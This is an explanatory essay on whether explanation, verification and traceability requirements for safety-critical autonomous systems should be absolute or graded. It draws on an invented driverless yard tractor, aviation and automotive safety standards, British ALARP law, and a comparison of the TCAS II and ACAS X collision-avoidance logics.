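# Absolute and graded requirements for explanation, verification and traceability in safety-critical autonomous systems

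## What these systems are and what is asked of them

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses how to reach a goal set by people, and whose failure can injure or kill. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and some industrial robots. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation partly by the machine's surroundings. The paper classes an assembly-line robot as automated, even if it runs without supervision, because its workplace is so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do. An autonomous system has to act in places where nobody could list every situation beforehand.

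Regulators, engineers and accident investigators want an explanation of what a safety-critical autonomous system did, verification that it meets its requirements, and traceability, which is a record that connects requirements to the finished product and events to their causes. Engineers know how to provide all three for software that people wrote line by line, but this is much harder when parts of the software are produced by machine learning, which performs better in many tasks. Some people treat these demands as absolute requirements, which a maker must meet in full before deployment, while others treat them as graded requirements, whose level rises with a stated factor, usually the severity of a failure.

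One example of such a system is the driverless yard tractor. Yard tractors are the stubby trucks that move trailers around warehouses and cargo yards (Krome, *The Stubby Truck You See At Warehouses Is Called A Yard Goat*, 2026). Fernride put driverless ones into paid service at the Estonian port of Muuga, with nobody in the cab and one remote operator watching three vehicles, after the inspection body TÜV SÜD certified the system under the EU Machinery Directive (FreightWaves, *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe*). Borrás reports a five-year agreement to run self-driving electric yard trucks at large customer sites in North America (*Autonomous Orange*, 2026).

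The tractor in the example and its numbers are invented. It pulls trailers between a gate and a row of loading docks at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). It is dusk, with light rain. An upright shape is twenty metres ahead, at the corner of a parked trailer and one step from the tractor's lane. It may be a worker about to walk out or a loose tarpaulin. The tractor will reach the corner in four seconds. Driving on could kill a worker, but a tractor that stopped for every tarpaulin would be useless in a yard.

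### One decision, from sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers build each stage separately and specify what it passes to the next.

An autonomous system first senses its surroundings. The robotaxi company Waymo describes each sensor's role in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures three-dimensional shape. Cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. On the tractor, the camera shows a dim vertical patch, the lidar returns a few dozen points on a surface 1.7 metres high, and the radar detects no movement. Programmers usually write the software for this stage by hand, since it consists mostly of signal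 processing and calibration.

Perception must identify the shape, and it mostly uses machine learning to do so. The *reference implementation* of Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a neural network by default to find objects in lidar data. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts on labelled examples until the outputs are correct. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. It traditionally uses probabilities, giving more influence to readings from more reliable sensors. Fusion can also be learned, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single trained component that takes in camera, lidar and radar data together. Suppose the fused estimate is a probability of 0.65 that the shape is a person.

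Prediction estimates where the shape will be over the next few seconds. A simple hand-written predictor assumes that everything keeps its present velocity, so it wrongly predicts that a worker standing still but about to step into the lane will stay put. A predictor trained on recorded movements can give several possible paths with a probability for each, such as a 0.2 chance that the shape enters the lane within three seconds. In Autoware, the planning component receives each object's class, shape and predicted paths.

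The planner then chooses what to do and may use any of the three kinds of logic. One hand-written module in the software catalogue ROS Index calculates where the vehicle ahead will stop, assuming it slows at a constant rate, and sets its own vehicle's stopping point a safety margin short of that. Probabilistic planning would weigh the likelihood and harm of hitting someone against the seconds lost by braking. A learned planner generates a path directly, as Waymo's does. The control stage then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, usually through hand-written equations.

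Many vehicles carry a separate emergency brake as well. The steps in the Autoware Foundation's *autoware autonomous emergency braking* are short enough to read in a minute: predict the vehicle's own path, collect the obstacles, estimate the speed of the closest one, check for a collision, send the stop signal. TIER IV's *autoware autonomous emergency braking*, documentation for the same module, gives the reason for checking only the closest point: if that one is at a safe distance, the rest are too. For an obstacle standing in the tractor's path, a rule of this kind could say that the vehicle brakes hard whenever the gap falls below

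d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, a the deceleration and m a margin. With v = 5 m/s, t = 0.5 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and m = 2 m, the distance is 2.5 + 5 + 2 = 9.5 metres. The rule works the same for a person and for a post. But it reacts only to what is in the path, and the shape at the corner is still beside it. Slowing down early for a worker who might step out depends on recognising a worker.

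Some makers have merged the stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines end-to-end learning as a direct mapping from raw sensor inputs to steering, throttle and braking. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to this approach in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network. An end-to-end tractor may have no intermediate output where an engineer could read "person, 0.65".

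Waymo took a middle course. Its models are learned throughout but also output readable items such as objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it differs from the 9.5-metre rule. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software argues that competitors' single end-to-end systems introduce risks, though Waymo sells the alternative. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the choice a compromise because explicit symbolic logic is often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned logic typically scales better.

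### Explanation, verification and traceability

An explanation is information about why a system acted as it did, in a form the recipient can use. The tractor's maker would have to provide, for example, a message telling the yard supervisor that the vehicle braked because its software classified the shape as a person and predicted that the person would step into the lane. The explanation is faithful only if those factors caused the braking. If the network had instead responded to a floodlight's reflection on wet plastic, the message would be plausible but false.

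Explanation differs from interpretable decision logic, meaning rules or models that a qualified person can read and follow from input to output. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction between interpretability, a passive property of a model, and explainability, which the model actively provides. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that they built in a simulator and published with its safety documents. It is the nearest open counterpart to the tractor's person detector, and its learned models do not explain their outputs.

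Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, analysis or test. For the tractor, the maker would have to produce evidence that the detector finds people within, say, 30 metres at the rate the requirement sets. Validation is the check that the requirement was the right one to begin with. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians and leave out anyone sitting or lying on the road. A maker who copied them could verify the tractor perfectly and still have a vehicle unfit for a yard where workers crouch to connect brake hoses. (Machine-learning engineers also say "validation" when they tune a model on data held back from training, which is a different activity again.)

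Traceability has two largely unrelated meanings. Development traceability links each safety requirement to the design, code or data that implements it and to the tests that check it. To provide it, the maker would have to produce and maintain a table of those links. Decision traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system sensed, decided and did. To provide it, the maker would have to produce a time-stamped log of sensor readings, classifications, planned paths and brake commands, along with the software version that was running.

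Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in *Assured Autonomy* that it is critical for people to be able to trace the root cause of a failure. They note that determinism helps, because investigators can replay the event if the system always does the same thing in the same state. But a complete log is not an explanation, since it could contain every number the network computed without helping a supervisor understand why a tractor stopped.

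### The conventional chain, and where learning breaks it

Safety engineers use a method that long predates neural networks. They identify a hazard and write a requirement to control it. Programmers turn the requirement into a design and then into code, and testers check the code against the requirement.

The tractor's emergency rule fits the method well. The hazard is that the tractor brakes too late and hits something in its path. The requirement is that the software command full braking whenever an obstacle in the path is closer than d. A few lines of code compute d, compare it with the measured gap and send the command. Two tests check that the software commands full braking for an obstacle at 9.4 metres but not for one at 9.6 metres.

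Engineers follow these links down from the requirements to confirm that nothing is missing, and up from the code to confirm that nothing is there without a reason. In aviation, every line of code on board must have a requirement that justifies it (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, 2021). DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, adds a measure called structural coverage. Testers run all the tests they derived from the requirements and look for code that no test exercised. Such code points to a gap in the tests or the requirements, or to a function that nobody intended.

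No line of code corresponds to the requirement that the tractor recognise a person. The neural network's code multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, and the same lines would recognise runway lights with different weights. Tracing the requirement to the weights works no better. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) assume that mapping individual weights to specific functions is practically impossible, and conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. The impossibility is a working assumption about what people can follow in practice, not a theorem.

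Structural coverage fails as a test of a neural network because it is too easy to achieve. Nearly every input runs through the same arithmetic, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. An engineer could therefore meet the coverage requirement without learning anything about how the system handles people at trailer corners.

The upper end of the chain is also weak, because nobody can write down what a person looks like in every pose, coat and light. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about runways, where engineers collect millions of images and bet that the data will complete the specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the term "semantic gap" in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for the difference between what people intend a learned component to do and the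 explicit requirements they manage to write for it.

SMIRK shows how engineers try to turn a broad safety requirement into measurable ones. Its top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived measurable targets for the learned component from this requirement, including 93% accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. They then derived data requirements from those targets, such as including images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and generated 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians to meet them.

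Training data now determines behaviour that engineers used to specify in code, so gaps in the data can cause the system to fail. In the simulator behind SMIRK, all the road workers were male and all the children were boys. If the tractor's training images included nobody in a rain poncho, the detector might miss a worker wearing one, and a reviewer who read all the code would find no mistake.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that address it. They can then show that particular examples are covered, but not that the requirement holds in general. What engineers should trace requirements to instead of model elements is a separate question. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that practitioners could not, at the time, use machine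 learning for the most critical functions under the aviation and car standards.

### Assurance level, operational design domain and safety case

How much a broken traceability link matters to a certifier depends on the component's assurance level, which is based on how severe a failure would be and determines how much evidence the component needs. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure would be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Car makers use a comparable scale under ISO 26262. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the principle behind that scale, which is that development must be rigorous enough for the level of the safety requirement.

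Whether a trained network's missing traceability links violate DO-178C can depend on the software's level. Dmitriev and colleagues show that at level D, the lowest with any safety effect, the standard drops its objectives for the most detailed layer of requirements. If a maker treats the network as belonging to that layer, the missing links do not violate the standard, even though the network is no easier to read than at level A.

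Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because SMIRK assists a human driver who can still brake. The tractor has no driver, and a remote operator watching three or four vehicles is a poor substitute when there are four seconds to act, so the same failure calls for stronger evidence here. Needless braking is less serious on the tractor, because at 18 km/h in a yard it would mostly cause delay. For SMIRK, the developers rated it potentially fatal, with almost no chance for the driver to counteract it.

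Any claim about the detector must also be limited to an operational design domain, the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) in which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow, covering a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The tractor's might be a fenced, floodlit yard at up to 18 km/h, in dry weather or light rain. The domain determines which conditions testers must cover and what the collected images must represent. A maker can always make verification easier by narrowing the domain, but the vehicle then can't be used in the excluded conditions, such as snow.

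A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The tractor's safety case would start with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe in this yard, break that into claims about the brakes, the detector, the remote operator and so on, and attach test results and analyses to each. Borg and colleagues needed a large safety case even though they considered only one pedestrian in perfect weather. They followed the AMLAS method, which requires 34 items of evidence and argument for the learned component alone. Outrider, which makes driverless yard trucks, uses 14 safety mechanisms to guard against more than 200,000 hazards, according to Food Logistics' *Outrider Builds Safety System for Driverless Yard Operations*, and its suppliers review the safety case before their parts go into driverless use.

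A safety case depends on its assumptions. The AMLAS argument for a learned component rests on the assumption that the safety requirements set by the wider system are correct, which must be proved in the safety case for the whole vehicle. Topcu and colleagues add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For example, a sound case for operating the tractor inside the fence does not support driving it on a public road.

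## What makes a requirement absolute or graded

Suppose the tractor's maker has two planners, each with its own safety case (all figures here are invented). One consists of hand-written rules that an engineer can read, and it causes four collisions per million operating hours. The other is an opaque neural network that causes one. A fleet of 200 tractors, each working 5,000 hours a year, would have four collisions a year with the readable planner and one with the opaque planner. The maker can faithfully explain every decision of the readable planner, but only 60% of the opaque planner's decisions.

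Whether the maker may use the opaque planner depends on what kind of rule the regulator has written. Let e be the share of decisions that the maker can explain faithfully, so e is 1 for the readable planner and 0.6 for the opaque one. An absolute requirement takes no account of the system's benefits or level of risk:

deploy only if e = 1

In a graded requirement, the demanded level f(s) depends on a factor s, which might be the severity of the worst failure, the system's degree of autonomy or how heavily people rely on it:

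deploy only if e ≥ f(s), where f rises with s

Many supporters of grading add a minimum requirement m that every system must meet, however low the stakes. The condition then becomes e ≥ max(m, f(s)).

A compensating rule is easy to confuse with a graded one. It adds explanation and performance into a single score, so that good performance can make up for a missing explanation:

deploy only if w·e + (1 − w)·q ≥ T

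Here q is a performance score between 0 and 1, w is the weight given to explanation and T is the pass mark. Neither of the other rules contains q. If a graded requirement depends on severity, the maker can lower the requirement by reducing the severity, for instance by fencing people out of the tractor's lane, but not by improving the tractor's collision record.

### Verdicts on the two planners

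Under the absolute rule, the maker may deploy only the readable planner. The fleet then has three more collisions a year than it would with the opaque one, and the rule would still apply if the difference were three hundred. The outcome does depend on where the regulator draws the boundary of the system. The readable planner gets its list of objects from a learned detector, so its explanations start from "person, 0.65", and nobody can explain that number in the same way. A regulator who applied the rule to the whole vehicle would reject both planners. The yard would then keep its human drivers, and their collision rate would be the relevant comparison.

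To apply a compensating rule, the regulator has to turn collisions into a score. Let q = 1 − c/10, where c is the number of collisions per million hours. The readable planner then scores 0.6 and the opaque one 0.9. Suppose both clear the pass mark and the maker deploys whichever has the higher total. If explanation has a weight of w = 0.3, the opaque planner wins by 0.81 to 0.72. If w = 0.5, the readable one wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The result changes at a weight of about 0.43. It also depends on the scale. If the regulator divides c by 100 instead of 10, the readable planner wins at any weight above 0.07, although neither planner has changed. On the original scale with w = 0.2, even a network whose decisions nobody could explain would beat the readable planner by 0.72 to 0.68 if it had the opaque planner's collision rate.

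A minimum requirement rules that last case out. Under a graded rule that requires 0.5 everywhere and 0.8 wherever a collision could kill someone, the maker may use the opaque planner on a fenced lane where it can only damage trailers, but must use the readable one among workers. This result is awkward because it keeps the safer planner away from the people it would protect, and some objections to grading stem from it. The result depends on where the regulator sets the two thresholds and whether it judges severity before or after counting safeguards. If it counts safeguards first, an independent emergency brake that reduces the worst outcome from a death to a bruise might lower the requirement to 0.5.

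How much explanation a planner must provide also depends on whether s stands for severity or risk. Severity is how bad a failure would be, which is the same for both planners. Risk also includes how often failures happen, and the opaque planner fails a quarter as often. A regulator who grades by risk might therefore require 0.6 from the opaque planner instead of the 0.8 that severity alone would require. Its better performance would then reduce the explanation required, but not below the minimum.

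The discussion so far has treated the collision rates as known. If they came from only one million hours with each planner, they would be weak evidence. If two equally safe planners had five collisions between them, the readable planner would have at least four of the five about 19% of the time. This uncertainty affects both rules that use the rates, the compensating score and the grade based on risk.

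### Four meanings of "graded"

Someone who calls explanation, verification or traceability "graded" may mean any of four things.

The property that a requirement covers can come in degrees. An explanation may include one of the factors behind a decision or all of them, and a maker may have linked 90% of its requirements to tests or all of them. This doesn't determine what a regulator should demand. For example, the alcohol in a driver's blood also comes in degrees, but the law can still set a single limit.

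Confidence that a property holds can come in degrees even when the property itself does not. The tractor's software either always commands braking for an obstacle in its path closer than 9.5 metres or it doesn't, but the evidence may be two tests or a mathematical proof. In work for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind the aircraft software standard DO-178C in *Explicate '78*. They found that everything the standard's most critical level, A, adds to the next level, B, concerns confidence that the software is correct.

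The demand can also vary by component. An emergency brake may need far stronger evidence than the program that schedules battery charging in the same vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar division for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. In this design, readable logic chooses the robot's actions, while neural networks are used for narrower tasks such as recognising objects in images.

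Finally, a requirement can vary by recipient. *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) proposes a separate explanation model for each group of recipients, because an engineer fixing a fault and a lawyer assigning blame need different information. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, also sets separate levels for each group. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a less detailed explanation may be appropriate in an emergency, so that the operator does not lose time needed to avert the danger.

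A single rule can be graded in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a regulator could demand a complete explanation of every emergency stop, but only for accident investigators, and accept moderate confidence that the explanation is faithful. People could reasonably call that rule either absolute or graded.

### Grading in conventional safety engineering

Safety engineers graded their requirements long before anyone put a neural network in a vehicle. In the table of DO-178C's levels, the number of objectives comes from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, and the coverage requirements come from the company's *DO-178C Guidance*.

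| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main test-coverage demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Level B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Level C, plus decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | Level D, plus statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | Tests for every requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Part of this count can be checked against Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction. They list seven new objectives at level B, which account for the full increase from 62 to 69: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability and one on decision coverage. The two extra items at level A are the last kind of coverage and a check that the compiled program corresponds to its source code. Rapita Systems places robustness testing, which feeds the software abnormal inputs, at level C and above, but Holloway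 and Graydon find a robustness objective already at level D.

The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C, where the standard starts to cover low-level requirements and source code. The later steps add fewer objectives but can still mean a lot of work. At level B, for example, thirteen more objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it.

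A mistake in the tractor's code shows how the coverage requirements differ. The software should brake if an obstacle is in the path *and* the gap is below 9.5 metres, but the programmer has typed "or". Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, which one test with both conditions true can do. Decision coverage requires both outcomes, braking and not braking, so the tester adds a test with both conditions false, and the faulty software passes both tests.

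Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tester to show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. The tester therefore has to try an obstacle that is in the path but 50 metres away, and in that test the tractor brakes when it should not. The tester doesn't have to try every combination of conditions. LDRA, another maker of testing tools, puts the ideal number of tests at one more than the number of conditions, so ten conditions could need only 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

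DO-178C grades its requirements by software level, but within each level they are absolute. A maker of level B software has to meet all 69 objectives and cannot make up for missing one by doing more than required on another, although it may propose its own activities for meeting them.

The standard gives few reasons for its grades, however. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation, there or in its supporting documents, of why a particular set of objectives is enough for a particular level. Aviation's experience is good evidence that engineers can work with graded requirements, but much weaker evidence that these grades are right.

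In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) formally defines grading as matching the strictness of controls, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and consequences of losing control. Because this grades by risk, a good performance record can reduce what is required. The agency adds that grading may adjust the level at which a management requirement applies but must not exclude the requirement. DO-178C, by contrast, excludes requirements at its lower levels. The US Department of Energy's definition, *Graded Approach*, also lists factors with no direct link to harm, such as a facility's mission.

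ISO 26262, the car makers' standard, has four safety integrity levels, from A (the lowest) to D. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could arise, and for how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. Lowering one of these ratings by a class generally lowers the level by one. The rating for avoiding harm in effect measures reliance on the machine. For a missed pedestrian, this rating would be in the easiest class for Borg and colleagues' driver-assistance system and in the hardest for the driverless tractor. That difference alone can raise the level by two.

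British safety law uses a test with no levels. Employers must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE)'s guidance for its inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, explains the test through a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than it is worth in a plain cost-benefit calculation. The excess can be larger when the risk is larger, but HSE gives no formula for calculating it.

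In the case of the two planners, ALARP tends to count against the absolute rule. Switching from the readable planner to the opaque one would prevent three collisions a year, so the presumption is that the maker should switch. Losing the explanations would weigh against this if it created new risks, such as faults that engineers could not find. Otherwise the loss would have to count as a sacrifice of money, time or trouble, and it is not obviously any of these. Under this test, an explanation matters mainly because of the harm it helps prevent.

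Absolute wording does not always create an absolute requirement. British regulations on major accident hazards require operators to "take all measures necessary" to prevent such accidents, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* interprets that duty as equivalent to reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### What people have demanded of autonomous systems

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reprints one of the plainest absolute requirements for explanation. The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The form of intelligibility could depend on the context and the stakes, but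 an explanation was always required. For certain safety-critical uses, the committee also wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. It did not discuss a case like the two planners, where requiring the more transparent system would mean more collisions.

The UK Government replied that it wanted to balance transparency against the benefits of AI, and warned that overemphasizing transparency could deny patients an important part of their care. It proposed ways to make opaque systems easier to explain, but named no minimum that systems must meet regardless of their benefits.

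In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey mainly about software agents, Mostafavi (2026) writes that in high-stakes autonomous systems "formal verifiability and causal explainability are mandatory". This requirement is absolute within a class of systems, and the stakes determine which systems are in that class. It could equally be written as a graded requirement with a single step, where f(s) is 0 below some level of stakes and 1 above it. In practice, the dispute is then about where the step lies and whether a yard tractor at 18 km/h is above it.

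Schwammberger postulates that a system should not enter the market without "a certain level" of explainability. This minimum is absolute in that no benefit can make up for missing it, but it does not demand full explainability, and it allows stricter demands as the stakes rise. Since Schwammberger gives no figure for the level, nobody can yet say whether the opaque planner's 60% would pass. The paper is stricter about what counts as a correct explanation, which must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. A neural network rarely comes with such a model, and Schwammberger lists explanations for probabilistic AI as an open challenge.

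The weakest-sounding requirement is in earlier principles that Luckcuck and colleagues wrote with staff of the UK's nuclear regulator, which say that autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". It sets no level, so it is neither absolute nor a minimum, and its strictness depends on what "possible" means. Taken literally, it would rule out the opaque planner, because the maker has a readable one. If "possible" means possible without losing performance, the opaque planner passes, since the readable one has four times as many collisions. The judges in *Edwards* addressed the same ambiguity when they held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible".

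## Sensor fusion and probabilistic planning compared with hand-written rules

The example of the two tractor planners uses invented figures, in which the readable planner has four times as many collisions. Airliners provide an unusually good test of whether readable rules actually make a system less safe. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, uses hand-written rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, which does the same job by looking up numbers that a computer calculated from probabilities. Neither system's logic is a neural network, so comparing them shows what probabilistic planning can add without machine learning.

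### Combining two sensors

Suppose the tractor's radar puts an obstacle 20 metres ahead and its camera puts it at 22 metres. Engineers know from tests that the radar's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 metre and the camera's have one of 2 metres. The usual way to combine the readings is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The radar then has a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the camera 1/2² = 0.25:

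(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 22) / (1 + 0.25) = 20.4 metres

The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9 metres, which is better than either sensor alone. Simple hand-written rules do worse. A rule that ignores the camera and uses only the radar leaves the error at 1 metre. A rule that averages the two readings gives 21 metres with an error of about 1.1 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone.

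This step shows that a probabilistic method need not be opaque, since anyone who can do the arithmetic can check it. The radar counts four times as much as the camera because its typical error is half as large. The formula can still give a wrong answer, because it assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent and centred on the truth. If rain pushes both readings the same way, for example, the real error is larger than 0.9 metres. An engineer can find and question these assumptions because the method states them explicitly.

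*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X tracks each nearby aircraft with methods such as Kalman filtering, which repeats this kind of weighting whenever a new measurement arrives. If several sources track the same aircraft, ACAS X uses the best one rather than blending them.

### Choosing by expected cost

A planner can use probabilities in an equally readable way. Suppose that braking carries a penalty of 1, for the lost time, and hitting a person carries a penalty of 1,000. If p is the probability that driving on would hit someone, the expected penalty for driving on is 1,000p. Braking has the lower penalty whenever p is above 0.001.

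A rule to brake only when over 50% sure would let the tractor drive on at p = 0.02, although driving on then has an expected loss of 20 and braking a loss of 1. In effect, a programmer who chooses 50% has decided that hitting a person is only twice as bad as braking. A rule to brake above 0.1% would be just as easy to write and read, but the calculation gives a reason for the threshold and shows the value judgement behind it. A regulator may well think that hitting a person should count as more than 1,000 times as bad as braking. If it counted as a million times as bad, the tractor would have to brake for a one-in-a-million chance and would hardly ever move.

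The calculation also needs small probabilities to be accurate. If the detector outputs a 0.002 probability that a tarpaulin is a person when the true probability is 0.0002, the tractor will stop for every such tarpaulin.

The calculation also leaves out the option of braking later. The tractor is 20 metres from the shape and needs 9.5 metres to stop with its margin, so at 5 metres per second it can keep looking for about two seconds before it has to brake. Suppose p is 0.02 and the next look will settle whether the shape is a person about to step out. Braking immediately carries a penalty of 1. Waiting carries an expected penalty of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, because the tractor will brake only if there is a person. The planner should therefore wait, but it will select that option only if its calculation includes later observations and choices.

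### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a cost or reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the machine cannot measure the true state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The solution to a POMDP is a policy that assigns an action to every belief.

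If the state were always known, engineers could find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The computer starts with the last moment, when there either is a collision or isn't, and works backward one moment at a time.

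Solving a POMDP exactly is much harder, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. ACAS X uses a shortcut called QMDP, which first calculates the table as if the state were always known. In flight, the system weights each entry Q(s, a) by the current belief b(s) and takes the action with the lowest sum, Σ b(s) × Q(s, a). The tractor's 0.02 comes from the same calculation, with 0.98 × 0 for a harmless shape plus 0.02 × 1 for a person. However, QMDP assumes all doubt will disappear at the next step, so it can make waiting look better than it is.

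The solution is a table of numbers rather than a list of reasons because each entry is an average over every way the encounter could continue. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, state that their aircraft problem has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe. Dynamic programming takes all of them into account without listing them. Unlike the 9.5-metre braking rule, whose reason fits in a sentence, a table entry summarises more possible trajectories than anyone could read.

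### TCAS II and its hand-written logic

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to mandate the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if a collision looks imminent, issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb".

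Kochenderfer and colleagues, who worked on ACAS X at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe the main steps of the older system, TCAS. It first extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely they will pass. If both numbers are small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent for its own aircraft, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of vertical separation. Stopping the climb would not achieve that but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS advises 1,500 rather than 2,500.

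An engineer can follow these steps and say why the advisory was to descend. The full logic is much more complicated, with many further rules for sensor errors, slow pilots and changes of advisory. Engineers could read every rule and still not foresee how the rules would work together. Katz and colleagues note that any change to the logic can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

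The logic also relied on pilots behaving as its designers expected. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb. The other crew was descending as TCAS advised, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the accident, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later corrected the logic for that situation.

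TCAS has nevertheless been very effective. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews obey. Its main weakness in daily use is unnecessary alerts. Holland and colleagues found that more than 80% of alerts in US monitoring data came during normal operations, and about half of all alerts involved aircraft keeping a planned vertical separation of 500 feet.

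### ACAS X and its calculated table

The designers of ACAS X specified a model and a list of penalties, and a computer worked out the advisories from them. For vertical manoeuvres, five quantities describe the state: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. In the transition model, the other aircraft accelerates randomly and the pilot responds after a random delay. A near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large penalty. Issuing an advisory has a small one, and strengthening or reversing an advisory is penalised more than issuing it.

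The problem can require up to 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues calculated the table in about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and it took up about 300 megabytes. Once a second, the system on the aircraft updates its probability estimate of the current state, averages the relevant entries and selects the action with the lowest average penalty. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), which applies mathematical proof to these choices, lists 16 advisories besides "clear of conflict".

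ACAS X retains some hand-written logic. Katz and colleagues explain that it adds further penalties to the table's values in flight, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. It also adds a very large penalty to any advisory that conflicts with the other aircraft's advisory.

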